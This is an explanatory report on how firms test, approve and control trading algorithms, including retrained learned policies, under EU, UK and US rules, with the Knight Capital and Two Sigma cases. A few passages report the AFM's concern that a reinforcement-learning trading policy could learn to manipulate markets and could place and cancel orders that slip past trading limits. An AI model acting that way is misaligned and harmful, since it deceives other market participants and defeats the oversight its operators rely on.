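| Original | 330 | – | – | Full tests and sign-off |
| Week 1 | 342 | +12 | +12 | Routine release |
| Week 2 | 353 | +11 | +23 | Routine release |
| Week 3 | 365 | +12 | +35 | New sign-off, granted |
| Week 4 | 361 | −4 | −4 | Routine release |
| Week 5 | 319 | −42 | −46 | New sign-off, refused; week 4 version stays |
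| Week 6 | 363 | +2 | −2 | New sign-off, because the developers added an input |

The week 3 refit changes the policy no more than the week 1 refit did, and only the comparison with the last signed-off version triggers a review. Nasdaq's 10 percent warning for its weekly retraining lacks such a comparison. The broker also needs the list of changes that always count, because the week 6 version sells almost the same number of shares on average but now depends on data that could fail or be misleading.

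Approving the week 3 version moves the baseline to 365, so the policy can keep drifting as long as someone signs off on each step. Because the original tests stopped at 360, the new approval needs tests around the new baseline. The approver should also see the total change since the first release.

The broker should compare calm, busy and falling markets separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. A policy might sell 600 shares a minute in turbulent markets and 60 in calm ones and still average 330. The broker should also run the staged crash and the interrupted price feed on every refit, and a refit that fails either test should not go live. The developers can automate all of this, so most of the work under a strict rule is the review by people. If a full review takes two working days of staff time, reviewing all 52 refits in a year takes 104 days. If a named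 person instead spends 15 minutes on a one-page comparison of each routine refit, the total is 13 hours a year.

A named person should approve even routine releases, because Article 1 requires procedures for approving updates to algorithms and does not limit them to material updates. The designated person, the risk manager and the compliance officer should all agree to the rule at the first sign-off. The yearly validation should check how often the rule triggered and whether its thresholds still make sense.

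### The case for a stricter or looser reading

The wording of ESMA's definition and the risk of manipulation both favour the strict side. In 2023, the AFM considered it likely that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would learn to manipulate the market if doing so was profitable and other algorithms were open to manipulation. A policy may trade properly for twenty versions before the next refit finds such a strategy. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM also holds firms fully accountable for self-learning models and expects those models to remain controllable at all times. A firm that released a version without looking at it would struggle to show that it had control.

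The FMSB makes the best argument for a looser approach. It argues that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, whatever the technique, and that independent limits outside the model cap the possible damage. One of its case studies describes a currency dealer that updates its models on live data and uses reinforcement learning to set prices and execute orders. The FMSB concludes that existing model controls and trading limits manage the risks comprehensively. But the case is a constructed scenario based on industry discussions, and it includes no data on how often such controls have failed.

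A strict rule also has drawbacks. The old policy keeps trading while the new one waits for a signature, even if market conditions have changed. An approver who receives 52 nearly identical files a year will probably stop reading them carefully. Article 11 partly allows for this, because the depth of a review may depend on the size of the change.

The disagreement depends largely on what the policy can do. Trading limits work well against orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced, but poorly against manipulation, because a policy can place and cancel a series of orders that each stay within the limits. The FMSB concedes this in a second case study, about two firms whose learning agents make markets in corporate bonds. It asks for independent controls that can detect prohibited patterns, and accepts that the agents' autonomy makes it harder to decide how a firm should test the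 system.

The Amsterdam policy can only sell, so it cannot place a false buy order to raise the price, and pushing the price down would hurt its own result. For a policy like this, it seems defensible to run automatic tests on every refit and require full sign-off only for refits outside the approved range, although a supervisor who took ESMA's definition literally could still object. The case for having a person review every version is much stronger for a market maker that quotes on both sides of the book and may cancel at will.

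The bond agents are harder to test and sign off because they learn continuously from their own trades. A model that is refit weekly stays fixed from Monday to Friday, so someone can test and sign that version. An agent that updates after every trade has already changed by the time it sends its next order, so its test results describe an earlier policy. Under ESMA's reading, a firm could hardly run such an agent in live trading unless it froze the agent's learning between reviews.

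## What UK supervisors found at ten trading firms

Trading firms in London follow the UK's version of RTS 6. On 21 August 2025, the FCA published its review of how ten of them do this. All ten are principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Their owners bear the loss when an algorithm loses money. But these firms also supply many of the prices at which everyone else trades, so a faulty algorithm can disturb the whole market. The FCA had announced the review in a letter to the firms' chief executives, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) dates to August 2023.

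### The documents and the follow-up

The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. It checked whether the firm had skipped any parts of the regulation and whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. It then requested data and met the firms to discuss specific areas. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, though some firms left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT and the training of compliance staff.

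The FCA uses words like "some" and "most" instead of counts, so a weakness at "some firms" could be at two of the ten or at five. It describes no tests of its own on any algorithm and does not compare simulated results with live ones. It never mentions machine learning, so its findings cannot show whether firms handle learned policies better or worse than hand-written ones.

The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and asked for attestations where it thought them appropriate. These are formal statements, usually signed by a senior manager, that the firm has done or will do specific work. The FCA mentions no fines, and the review creates no new requirements.

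### How the stricter firms approve a release

Suppose a London firm has trained a policy to make markets in one British share. If it followed the stricter firms in the FCA's sample, several departments would have to approve the policy before release, and compliance staff would talk to the developers about what it does and how it would behave on the market. This conversation is especially useful with a learned policy, because nobody can tell from the code alone how it will behave. A compliance officer might ask why the policy cancels most of its orders within a second, and want to see 50 examples.

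If the firm later wanted to use the policy on a German exchange, the policy would have to go through the same review as a new algorithm, even after years of good results in London. Many firms in the sample review their established algorithms this way when they move them to a new exchange. A learned policy probably needs the review more than a hand-written one, because its developers fitted it to the London order book's price steps, fees and trade sizes.

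Firms released their algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with pilot trades, small real orders that staff watch closely to check that the algorithm works as expected. A pilot usually exposes common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the London policy misprices one order in 1,000. A pilot of 300 orders has a 74 percent chance of missing the fault. In full use, at 20,000 orders a day, the firm would then send about 20 mispriced orders daily. It would need about 3,000 pilot orders for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

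That calculation assumes the fault occurs at random. If it occurs only when prices move fast, a pilot during a calm week won't reveal it, however many orders the firm sends, so the approver should record which market conditions the pilot covered.

Most of the firms had a written definition of a material change. Some sent every change, material or not, to the holder of a Senior Management Function (SMF), one of the senior roles that UK regulators define. Some also checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

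Sending every change to a senior manager removes the risk of a wrong label, though few managers will read 200 files a year closely. Checking the labels afterwards takes less of the manager's time, but it finds mistakes only once the change is live, and a small sample can miss many of them. If the London firm rechecks 20 of its 200 "minor" changes and all 20 are minor, as many as 25 of the 200 could still plausibly be material. The firm could check every refit of a learned policy and only a sample of the other changes.

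### What a signature is worth at the weaker firms

At some of the ten firms, compliance staff knew too little to challenge an algorithm or took little part in the key processes. In such cases, their signature shows little more than that the paperwork is complete, and it makes the approval look stronger than it is. Suppose four departments each have an even chance of spotting a certain flaw. If they review the policy independently, all four miss it one time in 16. If three of them rely on the fourth, the flaw gets through half the time, though the file still contains four signatures.

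Some firms simulated too few kinds of market conditions. Sign-off based on such tests gives some assurance about the conditions tested but very little about others, so the approver should set limits that match the tests. For example, if the steepest price fall in the tests was 3 percent in ten minutes, the firm can add a control that withdraws the policy's quotes when a fall reaches that size.

The better firms searched historical data for periods of stress and quickly added new ones as they occurred. With a learned policy, developers also have to keep these periods out of the training data.

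Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithms were developed. The vendor may have tested quotes for 100 shares in a heavily traded stock, while the firm plans to quote 5,000 in a thinly traded one. An approver who relies only on the vendor's report adds no evidence to it. The UK version of the European Commission regulation lets a firm use a vendor's test environment, but the firm remains responsible for testing. The approver could ask the firm's staff to rerun a few of the vendor's tests at the order sizes the firm plans to use.

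Some firms tested their algorithms without a written procedure, and at some it was unclear who was responsible for key parts of a release. The tests may have been good, but without a written procedure nobody can establish six months later which tests the policy had to pass, or whether another approver would have accepted the same results. The signature is then only about as reliable as the signer's memory, and it gives the signer little protection if a regulator asks what they checked.

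At some firms, testing focused on whether an algorithm worked, and staff did not consider conduct risk, such as market abuse, as thoroughly until after trading. Sign-off then covers safety but not whether the policy trades legally. If the London policy has learned to place and cancel orders to move the price, the firm will find out from its surveillance alerts. In some cases a small number of staff were responsible for a large volume of alerts, and the lack of a formal procedure often slowed investigations. During a delay of five trading days, the policy would place 100,000 more orders. The firm could catch the more obvious patterns earlier by running the policy's simulated orders through the same surveillance system before release.

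Some boards received no information about releases. Each approval may still be sound, but these boards could not notice if one person had approved all 60 of a year's releases and refused none. A quarterly page with the number of releases, refusals and emergency changes would do much to fix this.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, which is the most reassuring finding. Many block any order that breaches a limit before it leaves their own servers. Some firms, though, had not written down who was responsible for the controls. An approver who accepts a policy with little testing because its orders cannot exceed 500 shares needs to know who can raise that limit to 5,000.

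### What the PRA expects of banks

Banks that use trading algorithms also answer to the PRA. Its supervisory statement SS5/18, *Algorithmic trading* (2018), took effect on 30 June that year. It also covers unregulated instruments such as spot foreign exchange, which is currency traded for near-immediate delivery.

A bank must approve each new algorithm, and each amendment to an existing one, under a process that reflects the risk. The departments' sign-offs have to cover normal markets and "severe but plausible" conditions. The bank must also have certain controls in place first, including limits on order size, positions, message rates and exposure to any one counterparty, and protection against out-of-date prices. Once someone uses the kill switch, only a person may restart trading.

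| Matter | Who decides or signs |
|---|---|
| Rules for overseeing algorithmic trading | The board or its risk committee approves them |
| Risks of a new or amended algorithm | The trading desk, risk management and other control departments each sign off on their own |
| Testing of the algorithm | A competent team that did not develop the code carries it out |
| Testing of automated risk controls | The departments that rely on a control authorise the design of the tests and sign off the results |
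| Restart after a kill switch | People named in the bank's procedure |
| Algorithmic trading as a whole | One or more senior managers, whom the board identifies |

In the fourth row, the control departments take an active part in testing. A risk manager who relies on the order-size limit decides how to test it, for example with an order one share above the limit, and then signs the result. This prevents developers from choosing a test they know the control will pass.

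The PRA also expects the test documents to record material differences between the test and live environments. It probably had hardware and software in mind, but a bank could reasonably also record material differences in how the market behaves. A line such as "simulated traders do not respond to our orders, so market impact is missing" would give the approver the most important caveat about the results. RTS 6 does not require a list of these differences.

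### An inventory entry for a learned policy

The PRA expects a bank to keep a single inventory of its algorithms. Staff who took no part in developing them review it at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see it. An entry for an invented bank's learned currency policy might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and overview | FX-17: splits large euro–dollar orders into small ones |
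| Status and approval date | In use; approved 4 March 2026 |
| Scope of approval | London execution desk, spot euro–dollar only |
| Restrictions | At most €2 million per order; off during central bank announcements |
| Owner | Head of currency execution, by name |
| Documentation | Link to the strategy, tests and controls |

The scope and restrictions show what the signature covers. If a trader uses the policy for sterling, anyone with access to the inventory can see that nobody approved that use. The FCA found similar inventories at many of the ten trading firms. Some included each algorithm's intended behaviour and risk limits, but a few did not list who was allowed to operate each algorithm.

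The PRA's list of fields omits the training data's dates and the version of the model's weights. A bank with a learned policy should add both, because the policy approved on 4 March may have been refitted several times since.

The PRA is unclear about how banks should treat such refits. In one paragraph, it expects them to classify any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm and to test and approve it separately. Read literally, that would include every weekly refit. But its only example is a regional variation, and elsewhere it allows lighter approval for some amendments. Lighter approval for refits seems closer to what the PRA intended. The PRA also warns banks against breaking a significant change into small pieces that each receive less rigorous testing, which is similar to ESMA's concern about small recalibrations.

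### The senior manager who answers for the algorithm

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individuals answerable for parts of a firm's business. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* describes its three parts. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval before they start. Firms must certify every year that staff in roles that could cause significant harm are fit and proper, and these staff normally include the person who authorises trading algorithms. Basic conduct rules apply to almost all staff.

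The PRA expects a bank's board to identify which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading and to include this in that person's statement of responsibilities. Board members must also understand the bank's algorithmic trading and its most important controls. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Risk alert*, sees a clear emphasis on senior managers in SS5/18.

The senior manager does not have to sign every release. But under the UK's duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in their area. If the currency policy sent thousands of mistaken orders, the senior manager would have to show what they had done beforehand. Useful evidence would include regular figures on releases and refusals, a record of what the simulator left out, and proof that the testers had enough time and skill. A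 compliance officer's signature would help very little if the officer did not understand the policy, especially if the senior manager knew that.

### What changed in 2026

As of June 2026, only one of the RTS 6 articles on testing, release and controls had been amended since 2021. That article covers yearly validation, and the change took effect in October 2025. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) lists the rule changes made in June and July, none of which amend RTS 6. By August, the PRA had not revised its supervisory statement SS5/18, which does not mention machine learning.

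The FCA said more about AI but added no duties. In *Regulatory Priorities* (March 2026), it told wholesale firms to test and validate new technology rigorously before deployment. It also promised to keep monitoring the use of algorithms and talking to principal trading firms about how they govern and test AI. The document repeats figures from a 2024 survey of financial firms, in which 46 percent reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34 percent a complete one. The law firm CMS observed in *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* that the FCA did not mention formal guidance on adopting AI.

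The FCA instead published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which appeared on 19 October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it contains 20 short case studies, which cover machine learning and tools bought from vendors. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, and others set up governance only after deployment. The FCA also warned firms against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise. Much of the publication concerns consumers, so it is of less practical use to trading firms than the 2025 review.

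Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* sets out the five levels of AI autonomy described in the FCA's separate Mills Review, published in July. At the "approver" level, a person signs off on key steps. At the "observer" level, the AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it, which is closer to how a learned trading policy works after release. Mondaq cautions that the review concerns retail finance and that wholesale firms should not assume its findings apply to them.

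Four days after the October examples, Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reported that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, believes AI has magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse. Neither the 2025 review nor SS5/18 explains when a retrained model needs new tests, though ESMA has given its view on this.

The senior manager regime may change more than the trading rules will. On 22 October 2026, the FCA and the PRA proposed to end certification and to let firms merely notify them of some senior appointments. Firms would check staff's honesty and competence when appointing them and whenever there was reason to, instead of every year. This would probably make little difference to sign-off, because a general check is a poor test of whether someone understands a neural network.

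The regulators also want to abolish SMF18, which could matter more to algorithmic trading. Banks and larger firms use this role for senior managers whose area no other SMF covers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would have to give these responsibilities to other senior managers, and that the duty of responsibility would stay. A firm whose head of electronic trading holds the SMF18 role would need someone else to answer for its algorithms, perhaps a chief executive who knows much less about them. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027, to take effect about six months later.

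## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the US market access rule

The ten UK trading firms all had adequate pre-trade controls. Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, had some controls in 2012, but too few at the point where orders left the firm. On 1 August that year, one of its programs bought and sold unwanted shares for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

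Knight's hand-written program used no machine learning. The case still applies to learned policies because the fault arose when staff copied new software to live servers, a step in any release. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### The server that kept the old code

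Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders of 100, and it should stop once 1,000 shares have traded.

The router also contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

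The New York Stock Exchange was preparing to launch a program for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part, and intended it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function the router runs. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

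Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when the router handled some pre-market orders. By the opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

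After the opening, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its loss was about 7 percent of the combined $6.65 billion. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

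Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those servers too because incoming orders still carried the flag.

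Firms often respond to a bad release by rolling back to the previous version, but at Knight this made things worse. An approver should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the rollback with the orders the firm would be receiving at the time.

Knight's positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million, roughly a ninth of the final figure. But Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

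### What a broker must have in place

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, a trading venue not registered as an exchange. The SEC explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), its release adopting the rule, that this includes brokers that give customers direct access to the market. A hedge fund that sends its policy's orders through a broker's connection therefore depends on the broker's controls.

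The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. In particular, they must prevent:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with mistaken prices or sizes, judged one by one or over a short period, and duplicate orders
- orders that would break other regulations

The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. At their average pace of growth, its positions would have passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control that could block orders. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it ran late when trading was heavy. It did not display the limits or send alerts.

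Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that were still waiting to trade. For example, a desk with a $10 million limit could hold $9 million of shares and have another $5 million of buy orders in the market. It would be within its limit, but would end up $4 million over if all the orders filled.

Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5 percent of the best quote, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders. The firm's other checks for mistaken orders came before the router, so they applied only to the 212 ordinary customer orders and could not catch the millions the router then sent.

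Unlike the EU rules, Rule 15c3-5 does not require anyone to authorise individual algorithms. But the SEC also found that Knight had broken the rule's general risk-management requirement because it lacked adequate controls over installing new code. A US broker that releases a learned policy carelessly could break the rule in the same way, even though the rule lists no tests for the policy itself.

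### The yearly review and the chief executive's certification

A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls and procedures comply with the rule. One named person therefore vouches for the whole system, much as under the UK's senior manager regime.

Knight went through most of these steps. Its compliance department met the business and technology staff before the rule took effect in July 2011, and they concluded that the firm complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so nobody noticed that it was missing controls.

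The written description of Knight's systems was still incomplete in July 2012, a year after the deadline. Knight had written procedures for reviewing its controls, but staff disagreed about whether some of these procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The router team had no written procedures for developing and installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

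Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test to produce live quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC considered the certification defective because a firm can have a process for checking its controls and still have inadequate controls. The wording was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. He had received a report with supporting certifications from eight senior employees, which contained a similar error.

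Correct wording would not have stopped the loss. All nine people believed that Knight complied, and they would presumably have signed the proper version too. The certification was only as good as a review that had not asked about the router. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification, which is a better foundation than a list of them. (FINRA is the industry body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision.)

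The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3 percent of the loss, so the loss was a much stronger incentive to improve.

### FINRA's guidance and the registration of developers

In March 2015, FINRA published Regulatory Notice 15-09, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, which drew on its investigations of firms with faulty algorithms. Several of its suggestions address failures like Knight's:

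- Track new code and material changes, with a review of test results and a suitable approval procedure.
- Have people other than the developers test the code.
- Validate new or materially changed code more than once before it goes live.
- Start with a small pilot where feasible, and expand it only as results are confirmed.
- Watch newly installed code more closely, in real time.
- Make it possible to disable an algorithm in very few steps.

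These are suggestions, while the EU's release limits and emergency stop are legal requirements. FINRA also warns that following the notice may not satisfy a firm's legal duties.

A pilot would have helped Knight only if it had reached the eighth server. If the router had assigned orders to servers evenly and at random, a pilot of ten orders would have missed that server 26 percent of the time. Sending one small order through each of the eight servers would have found the fault. Knight's gradual installation did not serve as a pilot because the exchange's program had not started, so the new function had no real orders to handle.

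Since 30 January 2017, FINRA has also required certain developers to pass an exam and register as securities traders. Regulatory Notice 16-21, *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, explains that this applies to people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or certain related securities, and to those who supervise this work day to day. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm complies with the rules.

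A head trader who designs a strategy and a lead developer who runs the team that builds it must both register, but a junior programmer on the team usually doesn't have to. If the firm buys an algorithm and leaves it unchanged, the person who monitors its performance must still register.

The registration rule covers routers that split orders as Knight's did, but staff who only install an algorithm on the firm's systems or test its connections need not register. The technician who missed the eighth server would probably have been exempt, so the rule does little to prevent the mistake that caused Knight's loss.

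The rule is also unclear about learned policies. FINRA generally defines a significant modification as a code change that affects how the strategy works. A weekly refit may leave the code untouched, so a literal reader could conclude that no registered person needs to be responsible for it. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a cautious firm would make a registered person responsible for refits as well.

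### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The duties seem to have stayed the same. As of May 2026, FINRA's *Registration Categories* still includes the requirement for developers. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) reports that the SEC asked for comments that July on extending the market access rule's record-keeping requirements, with the yearly certification still in place.

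The SEC has proposed one amendment to Rule 15c3-5, in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The main proposal would repeal the rule that requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than the best displayed elsewhere. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) explains that the market access rule would change because it refers to "protected quotations", a term tied to the rule the SEC wants to repeal. The SEC describes these changes as conforming, which suggests that the controls and the certification would remain. Comments closed on 17 August 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet.

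### Which check would have caught the fault?

The SEC names three checks that could have prevented the incident: retesting Power Peg in 2005, checking the installation a second time, and monitoring the warning e-mails. Two other controls could have limited the damage after the market opened.

| Check | When | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | 2005 | Shows that Power Peg no longer stops |
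| Have a second person check all eight servers | Before 1 August 2012 | Finds the old code before any orders arrive |
| Treat the e-mails as alerts | 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Gives staff up to 89 minutes to find the fault |
| Compare the router's outgoing orders with its incoming ones | After 9:30 a.m. | Blocks orders beyond what customers asked for |
| Block orders at a firm-wide capital limit | After 9:30 a.m. | Stops the trading once it reaches the limit |
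| Approve simulated results for the new code | Before release | Probably finds nothing wrong |

The second person's check is the best single safeguard because it would have found the fault before any money was at risk, and the checker wouldn't have needed to understand trading. A program can do most of this check by calculating a fingerprint of the software on each server and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.

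This check catches only differences from the approved version. If the approved code is faulty, all eight fingerprints match and the fault goes live everywhere. Comparing outgoing with incoming orders, much like the running total that ESMA expects for split orders, protects against many more faults. The comparison needs to run in a separate program, because Knight accidentally disabled Power Peg's own counter while changing other code.

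Reviewing simulated results before approval would almost certainly not have caught the fault. The new code handled its orders correctly on the seven servers that had it, so it would presumably have done the same in a simulator, however realistic the simulated traders were. The fault arose because new orders reached old code, which could happen only on the live system. An approver can guard against this by signing off on one identified version, on the condition that someone other than the installer confirms that every server is running it before trading starts.

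Retraining makes this mistake more likely because it adds releases. A firm that refits a policy every week and runs it on eight servers makes 416 copies a year. If staff miss one copy in 1,000, the chance of at least one miss is about 34 percent. A second check that catches nine out of ten misses reduces that chance to about 4 percent. The same check could also reveal unapproved changes to model settings if the fingerprint covers the settings as well as the code.

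If a firm failed to update a learned policy on one server, the error could also be harder to notice than Knight's. A server running last week's weights would probably trade sensibly, with no flood of orders to alert anyone. The firm's live results would then mix two versions of the policy, and staff might blame the simulator when those results differed from the simulation.

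## Two Sigma and unapproved changes to live models

At Two Sigma, an investment manager in New York, many employees could change models that were already making decisions for clients. The SEC found that the firm left this weakness unfixed for years after staff had recognised it. On 16 January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against two affiliated advisers, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers.

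Two Sigma used the models to forecast how securities would perform, and it traded for its clients partly on those forecasts. Its modellers built the models from data, but neither the SEC nor the prosecutors who later charged one of the modellers say whether the models used machine learning. They are more like the price-prediction models that the AFM found inside Dutch firms' algorithms than a policy that chooses its own orders.

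### The database of parameters

A forecasting model consists of code and parameters, which are numbers the code reads when it runs, such as how many days of past prices to use or how much weight to give a signal. Two Sigma kept the parameters of some models in a database, and staff had warned that numerous employees had unrestricted access to it, according to *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Anyone with that access could change how a live model behaved without touching its code, so a code review before release does not protect against such changes.

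Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and no court has ruled on the allegations against the modeller, Jian Wu.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Employees recognise the vulnerabilities | SEC finding |
| November 2021 | Wu begins making unapproved changes | Allegation |
| August 2023 | Wu's changes end | Allegation |
| August 2023 | The firm responds to the vulnerabilities | SEC finding |
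| October 2023 | The firm has an adequate fix in place | SEC finding |
| October 2023 | The firm tells investors that an employee's changes caused about $170 million in losses | The firm's own statement |

The firm took almost four and a half years to respond. If the changes began when alleged, it had at least two years and eight months before that to prevent them all by restricting access to the database.

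The SEC treated the delay as a breach of fiduciary duty, an adviser's duty to act in its clients' interest, and added compliance and supervision charges. It did not need a rule on trading algorithms to do so. A firm that has never noticed such a weakness might argue that its oversight was reasonable, but that is much harder once its own staff have reported the problem. Investment Executive quotes Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement: "Doing nothing for years is not the answer."

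The two advisers agreed to pay a combined $90 million in penalties. This also settled a separate charge that they had broken the SEC's whistleblower protection rule, so the total doesn't show how much of the penalty was for the weakness in the models. Two Sigma also repaid $165 million to funds and accounts during the investigation.

### Gains for some clients and losses for others

*Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment*, an article in the local newspaper Our Town Downtown, reports that the unapproved changes at Two Sigma produced $450 million in unintended gains, some of them in funds in which employees invest, and $170 million in losses for other clients. On these figures, the changes made about $280 million overall.

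A risk manager who watched only the firm's total profit would therefore have seen nothing wrong. The adviser owes its duty to each client, so a gain in one fund does not make up for a loss in another. The split is also awkward for the firm because some of its own employees were among those who gained, although this does not show that anyone except the modeller knew about the changes.

The loss can only be an estimate, since it depends on what the approved models would have earned. If a $500 million fund returned 2 percent in a year and a rerun with the approved parameters gives 5 percent, the estimated shortfall is $15 million. The rerun is a backtest, with the usual faults, and the firm can do it only if it has kept a copy of the approved parameters.

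### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025, the SEC sued Wu and federal prosecutors announced an indictment. The SEC's civil complaint, summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models that he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them largely replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

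A firm that combines many forecasts can lose a lot if someone secretly alters one model to copy another. Suppose the firm averages three models' forecasts of a stock's return. Model A forecasts 1.0 percent, B 0.1 percent and C −0.2 percent, so the average is 0.3 percent. If someone alters C to copy A, the average rises to 0.7 percent, and a firm that sizes its positions in proportion to the forecast buys more than twice as many shares.

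The firm also underestimates its risk. If each of the three forecasts is typically wrong by 3 percentage points and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by about 1.7 points. If model C copies model A, the average is typically wrong by about 2.2 points, but staff who still believe the forecasts are independent will calculate with 1.7. This fits the SEC's allegation that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

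A model that copies another looks good when evaluated alone, because it does as well as the original. A modeller whose pay depends on the quality of the forecasts could therefore receive credit for a colleague's work. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that the firm awarded Wu about $23 million for the year as a result of the scheme. Wu said in a court filing that he was paid $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021.

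Prosecutors also allege that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, so the evidence behind the approvals would have been misleading from the start. They say that when the firm discovered the scheme, he changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

Wu denied responsibility for the losses in a court petition he filed in December 2023, before any charges. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and wrote that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The SEC's findings partly support the blame he placed on the firm. If researchers did commonly make unapproved changes, other models may also have drifted from their approved versions, which would make the firm's position worse but would not answer the SEC's claim that Wu misrepresented what his models did.

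The indictment has one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The SEC is asking the court to make Wu give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for investment advisers. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and no arrest, plea or judgment appears to have followed.

### What a signature still covers

The evidence behind an approval covers only one version of a model. Suppose a manager approves a model on 1 March after tests with a parameter set to 0.2, and a modeller changes the parameter to 0.9 on 10 May. From then on, the model trades without approval, even though the signature is still on file and the code is identical. If the database keeps only the latest value, nobody can later establish when the change happened or which trades it affected.

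The damage extends to models that nobody changed. Suppose the database holds the parameters of 200 models and someone has altered 14. Without a record of changes, the firm can't tell which ones, so it can't prove that any of the 200 is the approved version.

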